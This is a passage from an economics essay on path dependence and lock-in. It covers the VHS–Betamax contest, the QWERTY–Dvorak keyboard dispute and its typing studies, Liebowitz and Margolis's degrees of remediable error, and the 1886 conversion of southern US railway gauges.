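| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 34% |
| 1981 | 3,020 | 6,478 | 32% |
| 1982 | 3,717 | 9,417 | 28% |
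| 1983 | 4,572 | 13,645 | 25% |
| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 20% |
| 1985 | 3,387 | 40,977 | 8% |
| 1986 | 1,106 | 29,553 | 4% |
| 1987 | 669 | 39,767 | 2% |
| 1988 | 148 | 44,761 | 0.3% |

Beta production grew every year until 1984, even though its market share was falling. Sony's managers could have looked at their annual sales and seen a successful product.

Films on cassette mattered much less at first than people now tend to assume. In the late 1970s, three-quarters of American video recorder owners bought no pre-recorded tapes, and in 1983 some 40% still never used them. Sales and rentals then doubled every year from 1982 to 1986. VHS was in a good position to benefit, partly because RCA had given away two film cassettes with each recorder in 1978. Magnetic Video, which supplied them, built enough capacity to copy 2.4 VHS tapes for every Beta tape. By one estimate, VHS already accounted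 for 70% to 90% of American cassette dealers' revenue in 1980. Dealers stocked more VHS tapes because more people had VHS machines, and the larger selection led new buyers to choose VHS. Zenith, the leading American television brand, abandoned Beta in 1984.

### Luck, strategy or playing time

Arthur used videotape as an example of increasing returns. In his account, VHS and Betamax started out roughly level, luck and corporate manoeuvring shifted their market shares, and increasing returns then tilted the market towards VHS. Liebowitz and Margolis think VHS won because its tapes played for longer, which was what buyers wanted.

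The early history fits Arthur's account badly. Beta was alone on the market for almost a year and a half, and by the end of 1977 companies had made about 619,000 Beta machines and 449,000 VHS machines. If a small early lead had decided the contest, Beta should have won. But its installed base gave it little protection, because companies were about to sell tens of millions of recorders a year. Distributors and buyers had good reason to care more about how many recorders each group would make in future. In 1978 the VHS group could make 126,000 a month, 100,000 of them at Matsushita, against 65,000 for the Beta group.

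Playing time fits the turning point much better. Matsushita's four-hour machines reached the market in 1977, and Sony did not get beyond two hours until October 1978. In between, VHS's share of production rose from 44% to 60%. The evidence isn't conclusive because VHS makers also had more factory capacity, better distribution and lower prices by then. Zenith paid Sony $100 more per machine than RCA paid Matsushita. Still, RCA would not have sold a one-hour recorder, and its choice of VHS brought the other American brands to the format.

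After 1978, playing time explains less of VHS's success. Sony reached four and a half hours in March 1979, briefly passing VHS, and Matsushita responded with six hours in August. Either format could now record a full film or football game. Yet VHS gained about four percentage points of market share a year until 1984 and then twelve in a single year, just as the rental trade was booming. Increasing returns explain this later stage well, and they probably turned a lead that VHS had earned into a monopoly.

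Cusumano and colleagues think JVC's alliances and Matsushita's investment were decisive. They accept that chance played some part, but do not think luck or playing time alone explains the result. In their view, VHS would probably have won in the long run even without the rental trade, though Beta might then have survived as a second format. Sony's later experience supports them, since it built a network of partner companies to promote Blu-ray against HD DVD in the 2000s, and Blu-ray won.

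Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated other ways the American market might have developed. He found no point at which a critical mass of VHS users made the result irreversible, although Sony's actual attempts to recover only interrupted its decline. If he is right, Beta lost because Sony never made a good enough counter-offer, and a better one might have worked surprisingly late.

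By the 1990s many journalists thought it was settled that the worse format had won. Liebowitz and Margolis attacked this belief in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), citing a Los Angeles Times writer who used Beta and VHS as proof that market share and technical superiority seldom go together. Beta's supposed advantage was in picture quality, and the evidence for it is thin. Cusumano and colleagues, relying on magazine and newspaper articles from the time, say that VHS was clearly not better and that Beta may have been. They conclude that neither format ever had more than a temporary advantage in features, price or picture quality.

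Longer playing time also reduced picture quality. Matsushita got its four hours by running the tape more slowly and recording narrower tracks, and people at JVC objected that this spoiled the picture. A household that accepted a slightly worse picture to record a whole game got something it wanted. VHS therefore shows how a market can tip to one standard, but it is weak evidence that a market can get stuck with a bad one.

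### Testing whether quality wins

A single contest can't show how often better products lose. In *Does Quality Win?*, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) studied 19 markets for personal computer products, mostly software, in the 1980s and 1990s. Two trained raters converted magazine reviews into quality scores from 2 to 10. The researchers measured each brand's network by adding up its market share over the previous three years, roughly the time people kept software before replacing it.

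Market leaders lasted only 3.8 years on average. Brands overtook a rival in market share 34 times. In 23 of those cases the winner had overtaken its rival in quality that year or in the preceding years, and in another seven it was already better. Only four had nothing to do with quality. Microsoft's Excel passed the Lotus spreadsheet in quality in 1989 and in market share in 1993. Network effects seemed to delay the better product's success by a few years in markets such as spreadsheets, where people exchange files, and by less in markets such as personal finance software, where they rarely need to.

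Reviewers might praise whatever is popular, so Tellis and colleagues checked whether quality scores or market share changed first. A brand's quality score in one year helped predict its market share the next year, but its market share did not help predict the next year's quality score.

They also give a reason why network effects might help the better product. Suppose some buyers judge quality for themselves and others copy their colleagues. The copiers will gradually adopt the choices of those who judge for themselves, and the better product will spread faster than if the copiers had bought at random. But if nobody judges quality, the first product keeps the market. In this account, network effects amplify the choices of informed buyers, so the outcome depends mainly on how many of them there are and whether they can tell which product is better.

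These results are good evidence against the idea that popular software is safe from better rivals, but weaker evidence about deeper kinds of lock-in. Tellis and colleagues counted PCs and Apple's Macintosh as separate markets, so their test can show whether a better word processor replaces a worse one on the same type of computer, but not whether a better type of computer replaces a worse one. The only change of PC operating system in their data was from DOS to Windows. Microsoft owned both, and Windows could run DOS programs.

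In a published reply, *Quality May Not Win*, Ratchford (2009) adds that the sample contains only products that companies thought worth launching. Companies may have abandoned better products because they expected network effects to defeat them, and market data would not include those products. He also points out that new programs often succeeded because they could read the old program's files or came preinstalled on new computers. He suggests that operating systems, where he would expect the strongest network effects, may be a counterexample, because DOS and Windows had dominated for more than 25 years without being demonstrably better than the alternatives.

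Video game consoles are closer to the case that the software study leaves out, because a game written for one console usually won't run on another. Gretz and Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, repeated the analysis on the American video game industry from 1995 to 2007. Quality and network size both mattered again, but each effect's strength varied over the life of a product generation.

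### Platforms in the laboratory

In a real market, people can always argue about which product was better. Hossain and Morgan avoided this problem in *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009) by having volunteers choose between competing platforms in a laboratory, where they decided which platform was worse and how large a head start to give it. In standard theory, such a market can settle on either platform. The volunteers never got stuck on the worse one in sixty contests, even when it had a head start, according to Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), which quotes the results.

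If the sixty contests were independent, this result makes it unlikely that subjects in such a setting would get stuck much more than 5% of the time. In a summary published by Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), the two economists noted that modern examples of inferior platforms winning are strikingly scarce. In a second set of experiments, Hossain, Minor and Morgan (*Competing Matchmakers*, 2011) found that when platforms differed mainly in quality, the market always tipped to the more efficient one, even where theory allowed both to survive.

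The results were fragile. Heggedal (2012), in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, describes an experiment in which subjects again moved almost perfectly to the better platform, even when the worse one began with a monopoly. The result disappeared after the payoffs rose for outcomes that are not equilibria, like the 2 and 3 in the switching game above. By standard measures the game had not changed, because the same platform was best if everybody chose it, the same one was the safer bet, and the worst possible payoff on each platform was the same.

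Groups in a laboratory can easily solve the coordination problem, but whether they do may depend on what happens to people who end up on the losing platform, even though in theory nobody should end up there. Experiments also remove the hardest part of the real problem, because the experimenters know which platform is better and can tell their subjects what each one pays. People choosing a video recorder in 1977 could not know what ten years of Beta films would have been worth.

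### How long the VHS format lasted

Companies had made about 26 million Beta recorders by 1988, but few shops still rented films that would play on them. In excess momentum, newcomers ignore this kind of loss to existing users. Sony itself began making VHS recorders in 1988, according to a teaching case from NYU Stern, New York University's business school. JVC did not earn much from its victory either, because it had built the VHS network by sharing the technology openly, which meant giving up most of the profit that an owner would normally hope to collect later.

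Beta never recovered, but VHS eventually lost the market to DVD, whose players went on sale in Japan in 1996. The big film studios had stopped releasing films on VHS by about 2006, and the last company known to be making the recorders, Funai of Japan, stopped in 2016. VHS therefore dominated home video for about 25 years and survived for 40. Longer tapes or a better picture would not have revived Beta in 1990, but a disc that was clearly better than both formats displaced VHS within about ten years.

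The change to DVD was easy partly because little else depended on the cassette. A household could connect a DVD player to the same television and keep its old recorder for its old tapes. Recorders wore out after some years, and rental shops were always buying new stock. Households got most of their films from the shops, so neighbours didn't have to switch at the same time. Even when VHS was at its strongest, Sony sold another incompatible format, 8-millimetre tape, mainly for home movies. Annual production of these machines rose from 10,000 in 1984 to 1.5 million in 1988, while Beta was collapsing. People filming their children did not need a format that rental shops stocked, so the network advantage that had defeated Beta mattered much less to them.

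## The QWERTY keyboard dispute

A household could replace its VHS recorder without learning anything new, but a typist who changes keyboards has to learn to type again. Trained skill should therefore tie people to a standard more firmly than a collection of video tapes does. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that this skill had kept typists on the wrong keyboard for ninety years. His example became the most famous case of lock-in and the one critics attacked hardest.

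### How David explained the standard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Each key swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper. Bars that rose in quick succession tended to jam. Typists could not see the printing point, so they might discover only later that a jam had left a string of the same letter on the page. Sholes spent years rearranging the letters to reduce the jams. In 1873 his partner and backer, James Densmore, placed the manufacturing rights with the arms maker Remington, whose mechanics made the last changes to the layout.

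The early QWERTY typewriter cost 125 dollars and sold slowly. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 in the United States, and rivals were appearing that had no typebars and so could not jam. Two of these, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with an "Ideal" keyboard, which had the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, enough to write over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it too.

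David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and, he wrote, was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the beginning. From then on, a typewriter had to match its user's training, a dependence David called technical interrelatedness. This produced economies of scale, because every office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY training slightly more attractive, which lowered the cost of QWERTY typing for other offices. Employers had little reason to train staff on another layout, since a typist could take the skill to another firm.

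The third part of his explanation was that investment in typing skill was nearly irreversible. Retraining a typist was expensive, but manufacturers whose machines had no typebars could change the keyboard cheaply. It therefore paid them to adapt their machines to the typists, even though the typists might have done better with a different machine.

This account explains why the industry settled on one keyboard, but not why that keyboard was a bad one. To argue that it was, David relied on a layout that did not exist in the 1890s. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, and his colleague W. L. Dealey patented it in the US in 1936. They put the vowels under the left hand and the most common consonants under the right. Shipman, an advocate of the layout, explains on his website that most syllables alternate between vowels and consonants, so one hand can get into position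 while the other strikes a key.

David cited three kinds of evidence that the Dvorak layout was better. Its users had long held most of the world's speed records. Apple, which had built a Dvorak switch into one of its computers, advertised that the layout "lets you type 20-40% faster". David also wrote that in US Navy experiments during the 1940s, the gain in efficiency had repaid the cost of retraining a group of typists within their first ten days back at full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated in Reason that such an investment would pay for itself at least 23 times in a year, and they found it hard to believe that employers with large typing pools would have turned it down.

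### The Navy's test and the government's

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and concluded that QWERTY is about as good a design as any alternative. The Library of Congress and the National Archives could not produce the Navy's study, and Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy with an organisation called Dvorak International, in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. They suspected that many people who cited the study had never read it.

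According to an article in Reason, fourteen Navy typists retrained on newly overhauled Dvorak machines for two hours a day. They started at 32 words per minute, below the Navy's standard of competence, and after 83 hours they averaged 56, a gain of 75%. Eighteen other typists, who started at 29 words per minute, practised on QWERTY and improved by 28%.

The two groups are hard to compare. The Navy's report does not explain how the typists were chosen. It gives intelligence and dexterity scores for the Dvorak group, whose dexterity was well above average, but not for the QWERTY group. Dexterous people who typed slowly were likely to improve quickly on any keyboard. The report's foreword also mentions two earlier experiments, which the Navy had set aside as unfair.

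A worse problem was that the Navy's researchers scored the two groups differently. Three QWERTY typists began with a net speed of zero, so the researchers used the average of each QWERTY typist's first four tests as the starting speed and the average of the last four as the final speed. For the Dvorak group, they used the first and last tests. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Without that averaging, the gain would rise from 28% to somewhat over 50%, and using only the last test as the final speed would raise it further. Most of the difference between the groups would then disappear.

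Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies during the war, and he owned the patent on his keyboard. He conducted and wrote the Navy study himself as a lieutenant commander, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025). The Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters based on his results, but the Treasury blocked the order. His earlier studies were no more reliable. They compared children learning Dvorak at a university's laboratory school with older students learning QWERTY in ordinary high schools. The two groups took different tests and had lessons of different lengths.

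The US General Services Administration paid for the next important test when the government was considering Dvorak for its own staff. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, published the results in 1956. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days, or more than 100 hours, to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then continued training while ten typists of similar skill practised on QWERTY. The QWERTY group improved faster, and Strong advised the government not to switch. Galbraith and Kay add that he found the Dvorak typists less accurate.

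Strong's experiment was well designed for an employer deciding how to use 100 hours of a trained typist's time. It is less useful for judging which layout a beginner should learn, because all twenty typists already knew QWERTY and old habits may have slowed the Dvorak group. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of a few per cent.

Liebowitz and Margolis cite three smaller retraining studies. An Australian Post Office study in 1953 found no advantage for Dvorak until the experimenters changed the procedure to remove what they called psychological impediments. At Western Electric in 1973, six typists were 2.6% faster after 104 hours of Dvorak training than they had been on QWERTY. At Oregon State University in 1978, typists reached up to 97.6% of their earlier QWERTY speed after 100 hours of Dvorak training. Neither 1970s study gave a comparison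 group extra practice on QWERTY. This omission favours Dvorak, because even experienced typists improve with practice. But both studies also compared about 100 hours on Dvorak with all the typists' earlier experience on QWERTY, which favours QWERTY.

### A few per cent

Researchers can compare keyboard layouts without retraining typists by studying finger movements. *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use* (Norman and Fisher, 1981) tested layouts with a computer simulation of an expert typist. Dvorak was the fastest, but only by about 5%, and some alphabetical layouts came within 2% of QWERTY. Norman and Fisher concluded that switching layouts was not worthwhile. Liebowitz and Margolis cite three ergonomic estimates that put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. The accuracy of these figures depends on how well the models represent real typing.

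In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, West (1998) had eight experienced QWERTY typists (45 to 81 words per minute) each type common pairs of letters on both layouts, and found Dvorak 4% faster. He wrote that his was the first test in which nothing except the keyboards could account for the difference. But the sample was small, and typing pairs of letters is not the same as typing a page.

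These estimates agree more closely than the history of the dispute suggests. Apart from the studies that Dvorak or his supporters ran, the retraining results range from 2.4% slower to 2.6% faster after about 100 hours, and the estimates based on finger movements range from 2.3% to 6.2% faster. The Dvorak layout is probably slightly better for a skilled typist, but the evidence rules out anything like the 20% to 40% speed gain in Apple's advertisement.

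The finger-movement estimates do not quite support the conclusion of *The Fable of the Keys* either, because they all favour Dvorak. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, argues that firms in an ordinary competitive market compete over margins of this size, so an advantage of 2% to 6% should have been enough for Dvorak to win unless something like David's three mechanisms prevented it.

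### The contests of the 1880s

Liebowitz and Margolis also challenged the popular story of how QWERTY won, which attributes its success to a typing contest in Cincinnati in July 1888. In that story, Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist in the world, used a Remington to beat Louis Taub, who hunted for each key on a rival machine called the Caligraph. The public then credited McGurrin's keyboard instead of his skill.

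Liebowitz and Margolis searched the New York Times for 1888 and 1889 and found many such contests, in which McGurrin did not always stand out. In New York in August 1888, he typed 95.8 words per minute and May Orr typed 95.2. The following February, at a demonstration in Brooklyn, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words per minute for five minutes, and George McBride typed 129 blindfolded. Both men used the Caligraph, which did not have a QWERTY keyboard. People were therefore touch-typing on other layouts within months of the Cincinnati contest, and David was wrong to tie touch-typing so closely to Remington's keyboard.

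Liebowitz and Margolis infer that the other keyboards had a fair chance and could not surpass QWERTY, but their evidence suggests otherwise. Osborne typed far faster on the Caligraph than McGurrin did on QWERTY, although a manufacturer's demonstration and a dictation contest may not be comparable. If the Caligraph was at least as fast, speed does not explain why QWERTY won.

Resoldering a typewriter for a new layout cost only 5 dollars in the 1930s, and the two sides draw opposite conclusions from this. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a maker with a better keyboard could easily have entered the market, especially since most offices buying typewriters in the 1880s and 1890s had no typists yet. David argues that the low cost led rival makers to adopt QWERTY, since altering their machines gave them access to every QWERTY typist. His account better fits the years after 1895, when the makers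 did convert. But the earlier period, when typists were mostly learning from scratch, was open to competition in the way Liebowitz and Margolis describe.

### Where the layout came from

Sholes's letters contradict the claim, made by many journalists, that he arranged the keys to slow typists down. Galbraith and Kay examined about 600 letters and other documents from Densmore's papers in the Milwaukee Public Museum and found that speed was a constant concern. In 1877, for instance, Sholes complained about how much worse a machine is if it loses a twelfth of a second on each letter. Smithsonian Magazine describes research that reaches a similar conclusion, tracing the layout to the advice of telegraph operators, who had to type incoming Morse code as fast as the sender transmitted it.

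The best evidence about the design comes from the machine itself. On the early Remingtons, 44 typebars hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. Kay confirmed in repeated trials on an 1896 Remington that a single bar between two letters was enough to prevent this. The bars for the top row of letters alternated with those for the numbers, so no two letters in QWERTYUIOP were neighbours. This row includes E, R, T, I and O, which are among the most common letters in English. The two lower rows alternated with each other, which put sixteen letters side by side in the order QAZSXDCFVGBHNJMK.

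Hardly any adjacent letters in that sequence occur together in English words. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, counted how often these pairs occur in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, then repeated the count as if the same machine had used other keyboards.

| Layout on the 1896 Remington | Times neighbouring bars would strike in succession | Average interval |
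|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

By this measure, Dvorak would have been a much worse keyboard for the machine Sholes was trying to make work. Kay calls the rule behind QWERTY the infrequency principle, meaning that Sholes chose letters that rarely occur together where they had to be neighbours. Separating the most common pairs, which is the usual explanation for the layout, would have achieved little because an alphabetical keyboard separates them just as well.

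The continental versions follow the same logic. On the English machine, Z hung between A and S. German typewriters replaced Z there with Y, and Italian ones with W. French typewriters also used W, and replaced A with Q. The substitutes are rare letters in those languages, and Kay concludes that none of these layouts would have done better in another country than the local one. This weakens an argument in Reason that QWERTY's spread abroad, where its established use in America mattered little, shows how good it was for typists. It may have spread because foreign machines jammed in the same way.

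The counts show that the layout had this property but not that Sholes was following a rule. He could have arrived at a similar layout by moving letters whenever two bars jammed, as David supposed he did. The correspondence barely discusses the arrangement of the keys, so it does not resolve the question. Galbraith and Kay attribute the silence to commercial secrecy. They argue that a principle could not be patented, so the partners patented the machine, showed the keyboard only in a drawing, and kept the reason for it to themselves. But the partners may also have written little about the arrangement because they thought it unimportant. After trying the new arrangement in November 1872, Densmore wrote that the change made "but little or no difference", though he thought all machines should be alike.

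*QWERTY and the Search for Optimality* (Kay, 2013) provides stronger evidence of intention, showing that one of the developers kept using the principle to look for improvements after QWERTY was on sale. Smithsonian Magazine also reports that Sholes kept working on alternatives, but interprets this as a sign that he was not convinced QWERTY was the best system. Both interpretations may be right.

All the letters of "typewriter" are in the top row. David wrote that Remington's mechanics put them there so that salesmen could tap out the name quickly. Kay calculated in 2011 that this would happen in about one in 5,000 random layouts, and concluded that it was deliberate. But the layout was not random. If Sholes was going to put E, I, R and T in that row anyway, because they are common letters and the numbers separated them there, the chance that W, Y and P would join them is about one in 77.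 That is still suggestive, but much less so. Galbraith and Kay now doubt the salesman story, partly because Densmore coined the name.

### Accident, inferiority and the cost of changing

The dispute combines three questions that have different answers. One is whether QWERTY was an accident. The design was not an accident, whether Sholes reached it by principle or by trial and error, and Kay's counts show that it suited the early machines extremely well. This weakens David's argument less than it may seem to, because he had already described QWERTY as a response to jamming. In his account, the accident came later, when the machine that gained a small lead as touch typing spread happened to use QWERTY.

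More importantly, QWERTY outlived the machine it was designed for. After about 1900, typewriters that let the typist see the print replaced the early kind, although Remington kept making the old design until 1915. Jamming on the new machines depended mainly on the timing of the keystrokes, so the order of the typebars mattered less. People have now kept Sholes's layout for some 150 years, although it was useful as a solution to jamming for about 25.

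Kay has changed his interpretation of his results. In 2011 he took them as strong support for David and Arthur, because a solution to a temporary problem had become permanent. By 2025 he and Galbraith were arguing that QWERTY is not a case of path dependence at all, because it also happens to be good for modern typing. They checked the ten most common pairs and five most common triples of letters in English and found that QWERTY typists alternate hands on more of them than users of Dvorak and several other layouts do. Although Dvorak was designed for alternation, its users type the T and H in "the" with the same hand, whereas QWERTY typists alternate throughout the word. Kay's earlier interpretation is more convincing, because fifteen combinations are a small sample of English and the result conflicts with the speed measurements, which slightly favour Dvorak.

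It is harder to say whether the result is inferior, because that depends on the alternative. QWERTY is probably a few per cent slower than Dvorak for trained typists, but nobody could have chosen Dvorak in the 1890s. The alternatives then were the Ideal and Caligraph keyboards, which none of these experiments tested. Since Norman and Fisher found that quite different layouts produce similar speeds, the industry probably gave up little speed by choosing QWERTY over its rivals, but this is an inference.

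Switching to Dvorak saves time only if the gain in speed makes up for the hours spent retraining. A trained typist who became 4% faster by spending 100 hours learning Dvorak would make up those hours after 2,500 hours of typing, which takes less than two years at six hours every working day and almost seven years at an hour a day. The 100-hour figure favors Dvorak, because Strong's typists needed longer than that just to recover their old speed. Switching might therefore have been worthwhile for a full-time copy typist who stayed in the job, but not for most other people.

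Even for the copy typist, the calculation ignores other uses of 100 hours of training. Strong's QWERTY group gained more from further practice on the keyboard they already knew. As David had pointed out, an employer also risked paying for a skill that would leave with the typist. His mechanism probably did discourage employers from retraining typists, but retraining was at best a modest investment. David's description of it as a spectacular one relied on the Navy's figures.

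Liebowitz and Margolis also ask whether the error in any supposed case of lock-in could have been corrected at the time. The QWERTY case is weak by that standard. The American government considered Dvorak in the 1950s, when it could have changed the standard for a very large number of typists, but the best test it had showed no gain. Andreas Reinstaller and Werner Hölzl tried to defend David against Liebowitz and Margolis in 2009, but Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, thinks Reinstaller and Hölzl misread what the critics were asking for.

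David defended his position against the doubters in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 2005), which he first circulated in 1999. In a 2000 essay, he argued that the policy implications of path dependence were subtler than his critics presumed and usually quite different. QWERTY easily meets that essay's definitions of path dependence, which do not require a bad outcome. But in 1985 he had written that competition drove the industry into "the wrong system", and the evidence he gave for that claim has not held up.

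### Why few people switch now

Computers have removed most of the obstacles that, in David's account, kept typists on QWERTY. Anyone can change the layout in software for free, without others having to change too. David noted in 1985 that Apple's built-in switch already made this possible, but he correctly doubted that many people would use it. In 1996 Liebowitz and Margolis reported that few computer users had adopted Dvorak, and Galbraith and Kay find that QWERTY still dominates. Gamers often reassign keys such as Escape and Shift but leave the letters where they are.

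Critics of lock-in take this as proof that QWERTY was never much worse. It is good evidence that experienced typists do not expect a gain worth 100 hours of practice, which fits the speed tests. Most people have even less to gain than the typists in those tests. Galbraith and Kay cite a 2018 study of 168,000 volunteers in which the largest group were slow, careful typists. A few per cent of extra speed would mean very little to them. The study also found that self-taught people who use only some of their fingers can be almost as fast as trained touch typists.

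Beginners are a better test because they have no old skill to lose, but very few of them are new to QWERTY. Norman and Fisher recruited twelve students who could not type properly and gave them ten minutes on each of two alphabetical keyboards and one random one. Eleven of the twelve typed more slowly on all three than they had on QWERTY in an earlier trial, because they had already learned some QWERTY without lessons. People now start learning QWERTY before they have any reason to compare layouts, and the small gain from Dvorak gives them little reason to do so later.

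## What it costs to reverse a technical choice

Typists lost little by staying with QWERTY, since its best-known rival was only a few per cent faster in the speed tests. Other technical choices may have caused far larger losses. To judge them, we need to distinguish mistakes that people could have fixed from outcomes that look bad only in hindsight. In 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis proposed a test for this that divides path dependence into three degrees.

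### Error, hindsight and remedy

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, a factory owner may choose a power system that shapes the plant for decades, having correctly weighed its long-term effects before buying it. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people end up with the worse option even though somebody knew, or could have found out, that a better one was available and worth its cost. This is a remediable error, meaning that a feasible action could have improved the outcome at the time, even after counting the action's costs. The idea comes from the economist Oliver Williamson. Under his standard, anyone who alleges a market failure has to name a policy whose benefits exceed its costs, including the cost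 of administering it.

Video recorders can illustrate all three degrees. If VHS and Beta were equally good, VHS's victory did no harm. If Beta had potential that nobody could see in 1977, choosing VHS was an error only in hindsight. But if most buyers preferred Beta in 1977 and none knew that the others did too, choosing VHS might have been a remediable error, because telling them could have been easy.

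Getting people to agree on a switch might also have been expensive, and Liebowitz and Margolis treat that cost like any other. If finding out every possible buyer's plans would cost more than the better format is worth, then in their view switching isn't worthwhile and there is no error to remedy. They expect remediable errors to be rare because people who know they would gain from an improvement will pay to bring it about.

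David thought this definition made the category almost empty from the start. If everyone could be better off after paying every cost of escape, rational people would already have left, so such cases would be "as scarce as hens' teeth". He also objected that the cost of escape may itself result from the earlier choice. In the late 1990s, companies were paying programmers to repair old software that could not handle the year 2000. Economists counted the repairs as productive investment, but David saw part of the bill as the deferred cost of hasty decisions. The companies had to repair the code they actually had, although other programs and data formats that nobody had adopted might have been trivial to modify. (AI coding tools might make such repairs cheaper now.)

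The test is also weaker when the losers are not yet born. Liebowitz and Margolis mention them only briefly, as one reason other economists give for why a market might take the wrong path. Like the late adopters in Arthur's model, people not yet born cannot pay for improvements. An owner like the landowner in town B can act for them, because the price of land today reflects what tenants will pay in fifty years. But patents expire after about twenty years, and nobody owns a railway gauge or the convention of driving on the right.

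### The reversal inequality

Reversing a technical choice is worthwhile if

discounted gain from the alternative > conversion cost + coordination cost + catch-up cost.

The three items on the right make up the reversal cost. Catch-up, the work of bringing the neglected alternative up to standard, can be the largest when the established technology has benefited from decades of learning.

Suppose ten firms exchange files using an old standard. Each firm gains 1,000 dollars a year from every other firm it can exchange files with, so each gains 9,000 a year. A new standard would make each connection worth 1,500, or 13,500 a year per firm. The extra 4,500 a year, received forever, is worth 90,000 today at a discount rate of 5%. Converting costs each firm 50,000, so if all ten switch together, each has a net gain of 40,000.

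A firm that switches alone loses all its connections, which are worth 180,000 today. With the cost of conversion, it ends up 230,000 worse off. Switching is profitable for a single firm only once five of the other nine have switched.

For the group, the gain is 900,000 and conversion costs 500,000. Suppose the new standard also needs 150,000 of development before it works properly. That leaves 250,000 to cover coordination. The firms should switch if a trade association can organise it for 100,000, but not if organising it costs 300,000, which would bring the total cost to 950,000.

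In the second case there is no remediable error today, yet the firms would have been 750,000 better off if they had started with the new standard and paid only for its development. Whether there was a remediable error at the start depends on what people knew then and whether anyone could have arranged to share the development cost. These figures illustrate David's point about avoidable costs. He recommended that governments sometimes keep options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, so that people can learn more before committing. He accepted that the delay puts a burden on the people alive at the time.

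The result also depends on the discount rate. At 4% instead of 5%, the gain rises to 1,125,000 dollars and the switch is worthwhile even with the expensive coordination. Over long periods the effect is much larger. At 5%, a gain worth 900,000 dollars to people living a century from now is worth only about 6,800 today. If the first users could secure that gain for them by spending 10,000 dollars, the spending would fail a test based on discounted benefits. Liebowitz and Margolis define their degrees in terms of discounted benefits, so their test can include the benefits to later generations but give them almost no weight.

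### The southern railways in 1886

The best-documented reversal is the change of railway gauge. By the 1860s, the eastern half of North America had nine regions, each with its own prevailing gauge, and trains often couldn't pass from one region to the next. Puffert (2000), in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, finds that the first railway in a new region usually got whatever gauge its chief engineer had used before, and that later railways copied the neighbours they expected to connect with.

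Some early choices of gauge were close to pure chance. The promoters of an early Ohio railway reportedly liked the novel whistle on a locomotive left over from a cancelled order. They bought it and built their track to fit, at four feet ten inches, and most of the state's railways followed. Most of the South's pioneering lines used Stephenson's gauge of four feet eight and a half inches, but none of them grew into a large network. Charleston's merchants, whose railway had a five-foot gauge, kept promoting extensions until the route reached the Mississippi in 1857.

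Puffert also added geography to Arthur's model, so that each railway's choice depended on its neighbours' gauges instead of the total number of adopters. In his simulations, regions usually settled on a single gauge while the continent stayed divided, and each region's gauge depended on which lines came first.

Differences in gauge mattered more as trade between regions grew. In the 1850s, a break in gauge delayed freight by a full day. By the 1880s, railways used steam hoists to lift each car off its wheels and put it on another set, but the mismatched cars damaged the track, had to run slowly and could tip over on curves.

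Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, studied how the South changed its railway gauge. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, teams of workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track, and trains were running again within about 36 hours. The workers had adjusted some of the cars and locomotives in the preceding weeks. The new gauge, four feet nine inches, was close enough to Stephenson's for the same trains to use both. Between 1885 and 1887, the share of southern track compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29% to 92%.

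Gross puts the cost of the change at no less than 1.2 million dollars by scaling up the accounts of one large railway, though a smaller one spent nearly twice as much per mile. Puffert gives 150 dollars per mile for track and equipment and counts 15,000 miles over two years, which implies about 2.25 million. Both totals are small compared with the benefit to the railways. The smaller railway spent about 1.6 times the direct annual cost of its breaks in gauge. At a discount rate of 5%, permanently removing that cost is worth twenty times its annual amount, or about twelve times the cost of conversion.

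The railways waited so long because they had to coordinate the conversion. A railway on the edge of the South that converted alone would only have moved the break of gauge from its northern end to its southern end, and one in the interior would have cut itself off from its neighbours. The railways solved this through a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which they had set up with the steamship companies in 1875 to stop price wars. Its members discussed the problem in July 1885, committed to converting the following February and did so four months later. The cartel already had regular meetings, inspectors and a record of punishing anyone who broke its rules. It also kept prices up, which let the railways keep what they saved by converting.

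Gross estimated the effects of the conversion from the cartel's records of freight on 52 routes from northern ports to southern cities. On a route of 500 miles, his estimates imply that railway traffic rose by about 50% and steamship traffic fell by about 30%. The effect faded with distance and disappeared at around 700 to 750 miles, because a break in gauge adds the same cost to a short journey as to a long one. Total freight did not grow faster on the short routes that gained most from the change. Of the 36 routes for which he could compare freight rates, only two saw any change in the year after the conversion, and both changes were small increases.

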